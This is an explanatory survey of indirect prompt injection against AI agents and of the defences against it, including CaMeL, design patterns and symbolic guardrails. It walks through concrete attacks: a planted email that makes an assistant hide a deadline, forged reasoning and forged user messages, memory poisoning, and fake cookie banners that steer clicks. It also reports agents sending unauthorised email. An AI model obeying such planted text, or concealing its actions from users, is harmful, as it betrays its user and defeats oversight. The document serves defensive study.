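# Prompt injection and inconsistent guardrails in deployed AI agents

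## What happens when an agent reads outside content

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line, which it calls in a loop until it has finished a task. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user, through web pages, incoming mail, shared files and the output of other programs. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can plant text there to change what the agent does, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Developers try to stop this attack, and harmful actions generally, with guardrails, a loose term that covers refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers, software-enforced rules and requests for the user's confirmation. Guardrails are often inconsistent, blocking a request in one wording or setting but allowing it in another. Both problems stem from how an agent takes in text.

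### The agent loop

When a user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in, the question is only one part of the prompt, the full input that software assembles for the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this process for the company's coding agent. The client program sends several kinds of input, and a server arranges them into what OpenAI describes as a "list of items". InfoQ's (2026) summary of the same account lists the contents of the first prompt in a Codex conversation: a system message with general rules, such as coding standards; a list of available tools; and then text, images and files, including the project's own instruction file, details of the local machine and the user's message. Developers usually call the system message the system prompt, and it holds their standing instructions to the model. In a shared project, someone other than the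 user may have written the project's instruction file.

The model then outputs either an answer for the user or a tool call, a structured request that makes software act, such as "fetch the unread messages". The model cannot carry out the call itself. A surrounding program runs the tool, passes the result back and calls the model again, a role that GitHub describes as "purely mechanical" in the documentation for its Copilot command-line agent. Anthropic documents the same cycle for its own agent software, where it repeats until the model responds without a tool call. A question about which files a folder holds might take two or three turns, while reorganising a module of code and updating its tests can take dozens of calls. Every result makes the prompt longer. OpenAI notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to exhaust the context window, the maximum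 number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that the model can handle at once.

After a few passes, the sequence holds words from the developer, the user, the model and whoever wrote the material the tools retrieved. Special markers divide it into roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) considers five roles, each with a degree of authority (system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its replies). The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as commands. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a similar ranking, from the developer through the operator and the user down to the environment, and argues that most agents in effect invert it by trusting whatever the environment returns. The markers are tokens in the same stream as the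 text they label. Nothing in the loop described so far forces the model to weigh a sentence according to its marker, so the model has to learn this in training.

### A planted email, step by step

Suppose that one of the unread messages warns of a contract deadline, and another, disguised as marketing, comes from an attacker. The body of the marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. This scenario comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues on a public attack competition. A successful attack adds the following steps to the sequence.

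| Stage | What enters the sequence | Who wrote it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rules for an email assistant | Developer | Nothing |
| Request | A question about urgent mail | User | Their own question |
| First tool call | A request to fetch messages | Model | At most a line in an activity log |
| Tool result | The deadline warning, the marketing email with its planted instruction, other mail | The senders, including the attacker | Nothing, unless they open the log |
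| Second tool call | A request to mark the deadline warning as read | Model, acting on the attacker's text | At most another line in the log |
| Answer | A summary that omits the deadline | Model | A normal-looking summary |

The mail software worked correctly, since it received a well-formed request from an assistant with permission to make it. The user has a plausible answer and no reason to doubt it, and the unread flag that might have alerted them later is gone. Most agent interfaces keep a history of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. For this reason, their competition required attackers to hide the manipulation from the final answer as well as cause the harm.

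The scenario gives participants an advantage that some real attackers would lack, because they saw the conversation up to that point and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. A stranger sending bulk mail would not know that the deadline message existed, let alone its identifier in the mailbox. The other party to the contract might well know, or could guess.

Ye and colleagues trace failures such as obeying an advertisement to how models represent the source of text. They took ordinary web passages, wrapped each one in the markers of all five roles, and trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, and found that the style of the text affected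 the classification more than the markers did. The classifier identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with the markers removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user markers. In a test closer to the email case, they put user-style text inside tool markers, and in three models it was still classified as user text with a probability between 79% and 88%.

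The same researchers also tested an agent that had command-line access and a local file of secrets. They asked it to summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to send the file to an outside server. The command alone succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the style of the target model, success rose to between 56% and 70% on every model tested. Across 1,000 attempts at this kind of theft, the success rate rose from 2% for the injections that the classifier scored as least confusing to 70% for the most confusing. The classifier needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot run it on models they reach only through a company's interface. The link between confusion and success is also a correlation, but it fits the behavioural results and would explain why labelling tool output as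 tool output has not been enough.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The attack is older than tool-using agents of this kind. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence into French, would follow an instruction inside the sentence instead of translating it. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The phrase had appeared in a tweet that May, but his post popularized it. He attributed the weakness to developers joining a fixed instruction and a stranger's text into one string. He compared it to SQL injection, in which a malicious user name becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix in language models. One GPT-3 variant already accepted an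 instruction and an input as separate fields, but injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that such a separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

Goodside's example is a direct injection, because the hostile text comes through the user's own input. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions planted in content that an application will later retrieve. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. The two kinds of injection have different victims. Someone who types an injection into a translation service is attacking the service, whereas the sender of the marketing email is attacking the assistant's user and needs only an address to write to. A few cases combine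 the two, because the user unknowingly enters the attacker's text. Greshake and colleagues describe a web page that inserts hostile text into whatever a visitor copies from it, which the visitor then pastes into a chatbot.

People also confuse injection with jailbreaking, which prompted Willison (2024) to write a post distinguishing them. By his definitions, as given in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. A user who coaxes a chatbot into giving instructions for making a weapon has jailbroken it. However, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used references on security threats, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt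 injection. This grouping makes some sense because both attacks work through crafted input, but it hides a difference that the email example shows. Marking a message as read is harmless in itself, and no developer would train a model to refuse it. It is an attack only because of where the instruction came from, so a model that resists every jailbreak could still follow the instruction and cause the user to miss the deadline.

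### Where outsiders can write

An injection surface is any channel through which an outsider's text can reach the model. What an attacker gains depends mostly on the agent's tools, since the attacker can plant text to try to make the agent do anything it has permission to do. The table draws on the cases in Greshake and colleagues, Dziemian and colleagues, and Chu.

| Surface | Who can write to it | What planted text can reach |
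|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who publishes a page or a post that a search returns | The answer the user reads, links shown as trustworthy, data in the conversation |
| Email | Anyone with the address | The mailbox, private data, outgoing mail to other people |
| Documents | Authors and editors of any file the agent retrieves | Summaries, and other files open to the agent |
| Code repositories | Contributors, authors of imported code, people who propose or comment on changes | The code itself, the command line, secrets stored on the machine |
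| Tool descriptions and results | Whoever runs the tool; for results, also people who fill in fields such as reviews | Later tool calls, including calls to other tools |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saves after reading it elsewhere | Later sessions and unrelated tasks |
| Screenshots | Whoever controls part of the screen, such as an advertisement or a sidebar | Whatever the mouse and keyboard can do in open accounts |
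| Messages from other agents | The other agent's operator, or anyone who has already injected that agent | Delegated work, and further agents down the line |

Web pages are the easiest place for an attacker to plant instructions. Greshake and colleagues found that the chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser would follow instructions that were invisible to the person viewing the page, and they note that an attacker could use ordinary search-engine optimisation to move such a page up the results. The planted text can be short, such as an instruction to fetch a longer set of instructions from elsewhere. It can also be encoded or placed in an image, where a filter that looks for suspicious sentences will miss it. In some of the researchers' demonstrations, the attacker gave the model only a goal, and the model ran further searches on its own for evidence that supported the planted claim.

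An assistant that reads and sends email can, in principle, pass an injection on to everyone its user writes to, and Greshake and colleagues compare the result to a computer worm. Code repositories give an attacker more places to hide an injection. Dziemian and colleagues put their test injections in comments, configuration files and the descriptions that accompany proposed changes, all of which a coding agent has good reason to read. Their shopping scenario shows that an attacker needs to control only a small part of a tool result. The planted text sits in a single customer review and directs the agent to post a one-star review instead of the five-star review the user requested, then report that it posted the five-star review.

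Tool descriptions, which explain what a tool does and how to call it, reach the model earlier than the other surfaces do. In Codex, the list of tools is part of the first prompt, before the agent fetches any page or message. Chu describes tool servers that look legitimate to the agent but use hidden instructions in these descriptions to extract data. A user who has connected such a server is exposed even if the agent never opens an outside document.

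Stored memory is even harder to police, because the harm can come weeks after the attack. Chu observes that the planting looks like a normal write to memory and the later effect looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both. The attacker may not need access to the memory. MINJA, an attack in the survey, planted entries in an agent's memory in 98.2% of cases through ordinary queries, although that figure doesn't measure the damage afterwards. A milder version of the problem could arise within a single long session. Avala AI documents a small open-source agent whose model summarises older messages when the context window fills up, and a summary of planted text may preserve its effect after the original is gone.

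### Guardrails and where they act

Developers can intervene at several points in the loop, and the email example shows how much the choice of point matters.

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels text or proposed actions as safe or unsafe. If it checked the user's message, it would have only an innocent question about urgent mail to classify. If it checked the tool result, the text would contain the planted instruction, but the model would have to distinguish an instruction aimed at the assistant from those common in ordinary mail, such as a request to reply by Friday. If it checked the final answer, the text would be a polite, unobjectionable summary, and the model could detect the omission only by comparing the summary with the inbox.

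Trained refusal works inside the model as it produces its next output. Chu considers such training necessary but insufficient for agents, because developers have built it mostly on single exchanges rather than long sequences of actions. Learning to refuse harmful requests also doesn't address the planted email, which the model would resist only by ignoring commands in tool output. Ye and colleagues found that models fail to do this when the text sounds like a user.

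Software rules apply after the model makes a tool call and before the call runs, and they do not depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic lets developers attach hooks that block or modify a call. Avala AI's agent checks each call against a list to decide whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. Such rules can be very reliable against an action that the agent never needs, such as sending files to an unknown server. They are less useful here, because forbidding the assistant to mark mail as read would defeat the attack but also remove a function that the user wants. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing, which are hard to block with a rule based only on the type of action.

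A confirmation request leaves the decision to the user. It would help if it named the message in question ("mark the contract deadline as read?") and would probably fail if it offered to tidy up several messages at once. Willison has publicised a design rule, the "agents rule of two", under which an agent that needs all three of a set of risky properties in one session should not run without human approval or another reliable check. Two of these properties are processing untrustworthy input and having access to private data or sensitive systems, and the email assistant has at least these two as soon as it opens the inbox.

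Chu generalises the point about placement into a formal claim that a defence that inspects only one layer of an agent adds nothing against an attack whose text is entirely in another. The claim follows almost directly from its assumptions, and real defences can inspect several layers at once. Still, it fairly describes the situation of a developer who filters what users type but not what tools return.

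### Consistency, attack success and utility

An email assistant should mark a message as read when the mailbox's owner asks it to, but not when the instruction comes from a marketing email. A guardrail that treats both requests the same way gets one of them wrong. A consistent guardrail therefore makes the same decision when a change of context leaves the risk unchanged, and a different one when the change affects what is safe. Refusing every request is not consistent in this sense, because it ignores differences that affect safety.

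Ye and colleagues found a clear case of inconsistency. They attached forged reasoning to harmful requests, then had a second language model rephrase it to keep the argument but remove phrases typical of the target model's own reasoning. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%. When they kept the style and replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, the success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. The models' decisions depended mostly on the wording, which had no bearing on the harm, and very little on the reasons. Because a language model did the rephrasing, it may have changed more than style, but a drop of 51 percentage points is too large for a small imprecision to explain.

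Researchers test for consistency with matched pairs of cases that differ only in the contextual feature under study. Someone has to judge beforehand whether that feature changes the risk, and reasonable people may disagree. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, some failed, so a single mismatch within a pair may be due to chance and proves little without repetition.

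The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition behind the email example tried 271,588 attacks, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648. The ASR was therefore 3.2% per attack tried, the basis Dziemian and colleagues use, or 12.8% per attack submitted. Studies also define success differently. In most of the competition's scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and conceal it in its answer, whereas Ye and colleagues counted an attack on their file-holding agent as successful as soon as the agent uploaded the file.

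An agent that does very little can easily achieve a low ASR, so researchers also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. They can measure utility without an attack, which shows how much the guardrails interfere with everyday use, and again under attack. An email assistant that notices the planted text and stops work has blocked the attack, which keeps ASR low. But if it stops without mentioning the contract, the user still misses the deadline, and the task counts as a failure under utility.

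## What can be proved about preventing prompt injection

SQL injection, the attack that gave prompt injection its name, has a reliable fix called the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command template with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text, such as a surname, separately. The database interprets only the template as a command and treats the surname as a value to compare with other surnames, so it doesn't run any SQL the surname contains.

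Language models have no equivalent of that gap, because instructions and outside text reach them in a single sequence of tokens. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" within a prompt. *Why Prompt Injection is Fundamentally Different and More Dangerous Than SQL Injection* (2025), a blog summary of the post, repeats its description of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre advises concentrating on limiting the damage, since developers may never fully remove the vulnerability.

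This is an expert judgement about current models, not a proof. Two papers from 2026 try to prove limits mathematically. Neither result shows that prevention is impossible in general, and their assumptions help to show where a defence could still work.

### When true and false claims look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) questions whether separating instructions from data would solve the problem even if it were possible. Suppose an employee emails a request for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. A filter that removes commands would miss the claim of approval, because it isn't a command. The agent should act on the claim if the approval is real and ignore it otherwise. A defence that stops outside text from influencing any action would also make the agent ignore real approvals.

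To describe what goes wrong in such cases, they use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. A patient's test results can properly go to her doctor, for example, but not to her employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from disclosures to actions. In the planted-email attack from the previous section, they would be:

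- **Sender:** the advertiser who wrote the request.
- **Receiver:** the mailbox that the action changes.
- **Subject:** the mailbox's owner, whose interests are at stake.
- **Information type:** the action requested, which is marking a message as read.
- **Transmission principle:** the authority for the action, which the owner never gave.

An attacker can succeed by making the agent accept a false value for one of these parameters. Forged system markers misrepresent the sender, and an invented approval misrepresents the transmission principle. Even if the agent gets all five right, the attacker can still argue that the action would serve the user, perhaps by claiming that an important client is about to leave. If the claim is true, acting on it may be right.

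The formal version of the argument compares two possible states of the world. In each state, the agent observes some verified evidence and some unverified claims. Its policy assigns a probability to taking an action, given everything it has observed. Now suppose that the agent would observe exactly the same things in both states, but that the action is appropriate in only one of them. In the other, an attacker has produced the unverified claims. The proof has three steps:

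1. Because the observations are identical, the policy must assign the action the same probability, *p*, in both states.
2. In the attack state, the agent wrongly acts with probability *p*. In the legitimate state, it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p*.
3. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

If a genuine refund request is indistinguishable from a fraudulent one, an agent that pays the fraudulent one 10% of the time must refuse the genuine one 90% of the time. A better model wouldn't help, because the information needed to tell them apart is missing.

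The proof is short because it assumes a pair of states that the agent cannot tell apart but that require different actions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem takes the correct norm as given and does not show that such a pair exists in every deployment. They extend the result to every set of verification tools available to an agent, but only by assuming that each set leaves at least one indistinguishable pair. If the agent can look up the approval in a trusted database, its observations differ between the two states and the theorem no longer applies to that pair. The theorem also does not imply that the two errors are equally bad. A company may accept an agent that refuses every unverified refund if the only consequence is that some employees wait for a person to check.

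How often agents will face such pairs is an empirical question. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect them to become more common as agents gain autonomy. One of their several experiments on related failures used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version the sender claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and in the other the sender said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two guard models given only the emails could barely tell the versions apart, scoring from 0.43 to 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

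The researchers also gave the emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Running on LLaMA-3.3-70B, it sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that did not. The gap is only about four percentage points, so the false claim can't explain most of these failures, and the assistant was too ready to send email in either case. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The test's system prompt may have contributed, because it told the assistant to send email whenever it judged this appropriate and not to ask the user first, even though asking would have been the easiest way to settle an unverified claim.

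In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails designed to fool an assistant running on the same model, revising them after each failure. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. This is strong evidence that the model mistakes claims about what the user said for the user's own words. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's premise, because real and forged messages can often be told apart. An assistant could search the user's sent mail and find that a quoted message was missing, although an invented phone call would be much harder to check.

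More information from the user also helped. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked for both an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. At least some of these failures came from vague instructions, which a user can correct.

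### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, derive a different limit, which concerns the geometry of prompts and does not depend on missing evidence. They study wrappers, programs that receive each prompt before the model does and pass on either the original or a rewritten version. A developer might want a wrapper to have three properties:

- **Utility preservation:** it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
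- **Completeness:** whatever prompt comes in, the version it passes on is safe.
- **Continuity:** it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, with no sudden jumps.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper can have all three properties if the space of prompts is connected (roughly, in one piece). They assume that every prompt has a score for how far the model's response departs from safe behaviour, and that small changes to a prompt produce small changes in its score. Prompts that score below a threshold are safe. They also assume that some prompts fall below the threshold and some above it, since otherwise there would be nothing to defend against.

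The proof is easiest to see in a simple case where prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is its position, and prompts that score below a threshold of 0.5 are safe. A utility-preserving wrapper leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including those at 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. If the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged. That prompt isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. The general proof uses the same reasoning. The set of prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged includes its own edge, but the set of safe prompts does not, so the wrapper must leave at least one prompt on the threshold unchanged.

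Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a single prompt on the threshold may be harmless, so they add two assumptions. The score changes between prompts at a rate of at most *L*, and the wrapper's output changes with its input at a rate of at most *K*. For a prompt at distance *d* from the unchanged prompt, the wrapper then cannot bring the score more than *L* × *K* × *d* below the threshold. Prompts close to the unchanged prompt therefore still score near the threshold after wrapping, although they may be on the safe side of it.

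Clearly unsafe prompts are certain to get through only under a stronger condition. The score must rise from the threshold more steeply in some direction than the wrapper can lower it. The paper writes this as *G* > ℓ(*K* + 1), where *G* is the steepness of that rise and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes along the wrapper's own moves. Then a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through, not just isolated points. If the score can change as fast along the wrapper's moves as in any other direction, the condition fails and this result does not apply.

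For real filters, continuity is the hardest assumption to accept. A filter that deletes an email when a classifier's score passes a cut-off will delete one of two almost identical emails and keep the other if their scores fall on opposite sides of it. Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample of this type, a wrapper on the line from 0 to 1 that leaves everything below 0.5 alone and sends everything else to 0. It is utility-preserving and complete but not continuous. Dropping either of the other conditions also removes the impossibility. A wrapper that replaces every prompt with the same safe one is continuous and complete, though useless. And if the only two prompts are separate points, a wrapper can map the unsafe one to the safe one without breaking continuity.

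Actual prompts are strings of tokens and do not form a continuous space, so the paper proves a separate theorem for finite sets. It shows that a complete, utility-preserving wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Many useful filters already do this, for instance by replacing every suspicious email with the same notice. The replacement lets no attack through, although it destroys information, so a developer who wants to investigate attacks must log them first. The theorem therefore does not rule out a perfect filter for a finite set of prompts, but recognising which emails to replace is still difficult in practice.

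The researchers checked the theory's roughly 360 theorems in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This makes errors of deduction unlikely, but it doesn't show that the assumptions hold for language models. The experiments add little support. In one, the researchers mapped the behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid and found 66 unsafe cells. The first defence they tested changed nothing, so all 66 remained unsafe. A better test simulated a smooth wrapper that moved every cell. The theory predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and they did, but so did 65 others. With simulated wrappers that could jump across the grid, the number of unsafe cells fell from 55 to zero as the permitted jump increased from one step to eight.

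Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude safety training, architectural changes, hard blocklists, output filters, and human review. Their result also doesn't cover rules that software applies to tool calls, because they take effect after the model has read the prompt.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the mail

A developer can instead accept that planted text will sometimes fool a model and design the surrounding software to limit the consequences. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called CaMeL that takes this approach. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL turns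 this division into a program.

For the user who asks whether anything urgent has come in, the process could run as follows.

1. **Planning.** The privileged model receives the user's question and writes a short program. The program fetches the unread messages, asks the quarantined model whether each one is urgent, and displays a list of those that are. The inbox is still unopened at this point.
2. **Execution.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and stores them as variables, without showing them to the privileged model.
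3. **Reading.** The quarantined model reads the deadline warning and the marketing email. It may be completely taken in by the planted instruction, but it can only return an answer to the question the program asked.
4. **Labelling.** CaMeL attaches a record of its source to each value, so an answer derived from the marketing email carries that origin with it. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, describe these records, which CaMeL calls capabilities, as the basis for its control over information flow.
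5. **Policy check.** If the program reaches a sensitive tool call, the interpreter checks the values in the call against the developer's rules before allowing it.

The attacker wanted the assistant to mark the deadline warning as read. The program has no line that does this, and the quarantined model can't add one, so the attack fails at step 3 and never reaches the policy check. The labels matter when the user's request calls for a sensitive action. If the user asks the assistant to forward the warning to their lawyer, the program must contain a command to send email. A developer could allow emails to an address from the user's contacts and block emails to one that came from the body of a message.

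Separating planning from reading guarantees what Foerster and colleagues call control flow integrity, meaning that the plan alone determines which tool calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. This holds however persuasive the planted text is, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. The guarantee doesn't cover the data that passes through the plan, so CaMeL also needs labels and policies.

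In the email example, suppose the planner had written a simpler program that gave the quarantined model the whole inbox and asked for one summary. The model would read the marketing email alongside the deadline warning, and the marketing email's author could tell it to leave the warning out. The warning would stay unread in the mailbox, which is an improvement, but the user's summary would not mention the deadline. Reading each message separately prevents this particular interference, but CaMeL's guarantee about tool calls is the same in both versions.

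This design makes the agent less flexible, because the planner can't see the inbox and has to anticipate everything that might be in it. The planner can easily plan to summarise messages, but it would struggle with a request to do whatever the landlord's email asks, because the steps are in the untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues identify this kind of task as a fundamental limitation of the design.

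### Extending CaMeL to a whole screen

Planning is much harder for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, while an email tool has a fixed purpose. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write a program with many branches. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second check compares the description with a condition in the plan (such as "a cookie notice is visible"), and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks.

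They tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 37.7% of the tasks, or 109 tasks after excluding 30 that the benchmark counts as successes by default. With the defence, it completed 31 of a set of 109 tasks (28%) at the first attempt and 62 (57%) when one success in five attempts was enough. The paper's headline claim that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models uses the five-attempt figure. That figure is generous for an agent working in real accounts, where a failed attempt may already have sent or deleted something and no automatic check identifies the successful attempt.

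A smaller open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, appeared to do better with the defence, completing 29.0% of tasks instead of 24.4%, although the higher figure allows three attempts. With the defence, a stronger model did the planning, and Foerster and colleagues found that the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of model to read the screen. The extra computation was modest, with the defended agent using 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. A related design, Fides, consults the planner again at every step while hiding tool results from it, and used 29.6 times as many.

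Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the branches in a plan, which they call branch steering. Many browsing plans include a step to dismiss cookie notices, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one and links to a malicious site. The quarantined model identifies the advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it as planned. The false information changes where the agent clicks without adding an action to the plan.

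CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a rule about clicking at certain coordinates has no stable meaning. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught the fake notice in one type of banner but missed it in another. A second model used to check the first had difficulty distinguishing fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate tasks, and an attack that subtly altered an advertisement's pixels got past even the strictest version of this check.

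### Six patterns and a rule of thumb

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted input. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all of which aim to make it impossible, not just unlikely, for such input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | Restriction on the agent | What an attacker may still affect |
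|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results, though a hostile user can affect the choice |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
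| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only as named variables | The text stored in a variable |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before the untrusted data arrives | The values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | The query the model wrote before the removal |

CaMeL belongs to the code-then-execute pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this pattern would make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because untrusted messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. But limiting an assistant to a few tools offers little protection if those tools are powerful. Even if a file-organising assistant's plan only lets it search for and move files, an attacker could still make it find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

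The map-reduce pattern solves some of these problems by limiting what the untrusted text can produce. In one of the paper's examples, an agent collects this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to include it, but it can't make the agent send other files to a stranger. Drafting a reply to a client can't be restricted in this way because the task doesn't reduce to yes-or-no questions.

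The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they deliberately designed their patterns so that agents cannot perform arbitrary tasks. Asking the user to approve each action preserves more flexibility, but the protection depends on what the user can see. In their email example, a careful user would notice a wrong recipient but could miss private data an attacker had encoded in invisible characters.

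A simpler test depends only on what the agent can access. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker may be able to make an agent with all three find private information and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack, and a developer can check for the combination without predicting how the model will behave. Meta's "agents rule of two", introduced in the previous section, makes an exception for supervised agents.

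Willison's test is about data theft and can miss other kinds of harm. An email assistant that cannot send messages or open links lacks the full trifecta. The advertiser could still make the assistant mark the deadline warning as read and leave it out of the summary, because that attack does not require sending data out of the mailbox.

### Policies that ordinary code can enforce

Developers can also add fixed rules to a conventional agent without redesigning it around a plan. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call such rules symbolic guardrails and contrast them with guard models, which can make an unsafe action less likely but can't rule it out. One of their examples is an airline's policy that its agent may not help with a booking if the customer has already flown part of it. Developers often put such a policy in the system prompt and rely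 on the model to follow it. A few lines of code could instead check the flight's status and reject any cancellation the policy forbids.

To find out how many policies allow this, Hong and colleagues examined the requirements in three benchmarks for agents with specialised jobs. They judged that code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the values in a tool call. Simple checks could therefore cover about 70% of all the requirements. When the policies appeared only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks. In one of the benchmarks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, a stronger model, reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

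The rules did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and often increased it. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from a rejected tool call what went wrong and try something else. An agent that wrongly cancels a flight has no such chance. Unlike these rules, CaMeL lowered task completion on OSWorld. The difference probably arises because the rules block only specific mistakes and leave the agent free to change its plan in response to what it reads.

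The 74% figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave no explicit requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The few with precise rules all concerned specialised agents, whose limited tasks and tools make such rules easier to write. An airline can list the conditions for a refund, but a mailbox owner would find it hard to specify when someone might reasonably mark a message as read. For general assistants, the main difficulty may be deciding what the rules should be.

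Ma and colleagues try to avoid this difficulty by choosing rules separately for each task. Their system, ROPE, starts with a fixed table of the tool parameters an attacker could use to cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that Alice has emailed. Before the agent opens any mail, a language model called the router reads the request and decides that the account number may come from Alice. As the agent works, a labelling program uses the mail system's authentication to identify messages that Alice really sent. Before the payment goes through, a verifier checks that the account number appears in one of them. An email from someone pretending to be Alice doesn't count, however convincing it is.

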